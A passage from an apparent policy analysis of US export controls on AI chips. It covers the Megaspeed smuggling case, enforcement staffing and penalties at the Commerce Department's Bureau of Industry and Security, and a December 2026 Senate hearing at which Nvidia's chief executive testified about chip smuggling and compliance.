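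Blocking Megaspeed would strand customers and lenders that had done nothing wrong, and OFAC would have to defend its evidence in court while Justice was still building a criminal case. But a duty to notify would at least have made OFAC consider whether to block it. If H.R. 4291 had been in force on November 23, OFAC would have had to decide on all seven companies by March 23, 2027.

### Enforcement staff and penalties

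BIS has fewer than 200 enforcement agents, yet its staff spotted two of the largest known cases early. More agents and better data would help most with undetected smuggling, which makes up about three-quarters of all smuggling under Epoch's middle assumption. They would have made less difference in the Megaspeed case, where agents had a suspect in 2024.

Bureau staff also had trouble getting approval from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other parts of the government, two people told Reuters in August 2025. The Reuters story, published in Malay Mail as *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), adds that BIS had lost experts through buyouts, resignations and pressure to leave. A spokesperson said Kessler was "restoring integrity" to the bureau. A notification law cannot make up for these limits on meetings, because an official could learn of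 another agency's concerns and still not be allowed to attend the meeting about them.

Four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One put the number at 50 or 60 and said the cases were cut down after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Several said frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called claims of interference "completely false". The sources are anonymous, and unnamed sources for an earlier CBS report wrongly said that Commerce had gone 18 months without adding to the Entity List. It had added 29 parties in October 2025, about 13 months before adding Megaspeed. Still, the Super Micro case followed the path described in the later report, from BIS to an FBI investigation and an indictment.

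Commerce and Justice defend their record by citing 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump and an 18-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden years. They published no dollar amounts with the comparison, and a few large settlements can produce such a rise. Sentences so far have been short, and others are pending. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum for conspiring to violate the export control law is 20 years. Hsu faced up to 10 years at a sentencing set for February 2026, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027.

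The profits are large by comparison. In one case in Epoch's data, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million in China, where reselling them is legal. A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to double the money and faces perhaps a one-in-four chance of discovery. A listing is an even lighter penalty for such people, because they can register another company.

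### The Senate hearing of December 3, 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators from both parties were hostile. Much of the questioning concerned Huang's ties to Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who left Megaspeed in August 2025.

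Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators had little reason to find the lack of proof reassuring, since Huang also testified that Teter had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sell list for blocking some attempts to inspect shipments.

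By June 2025, Nvidia knew that the buyer had refused to let it inspect, a warning sign that would have interested US agencies. BIS treats a foreign government's refusal to allow BIS inspections as possible grounds for a listing, and it could have used the buyer's refusal as supporting evidence. No public account establishes when Nvidia told Commerce why it had stopped selling to the buyer. Nvidia did not have to file a report simply because it dropped a customer.

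Huang said that he learned of the ban only later and that the US government never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning that intelligence agencies can give to people whom a foreign service may be targeting. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates the affair from late 2024 to early 2026, when BIS was already investigating Megaspeed. If his account is accurate, officials shared their suspicions with one another before they shared them with Nvidia.

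Teter testified separately to two House committees the day before Huang's testimony, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang's account. Representative Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, said Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang described several changes, including a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to track the location of chips. Tracking could reveal that servers had been moved even when a warehouse was staged to hide it, if customers run the software and Nvidia passes on what it finds.

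In her opening statement, Warren said the government had the tools to stop the chips and did not use them. The committee agreed without objection to subpoena Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17. He could answer several questions the hearing left open, including whether Commerce ever sent the other agencies' proposal on Megaspeed to the End-User Review Committee for a vote.
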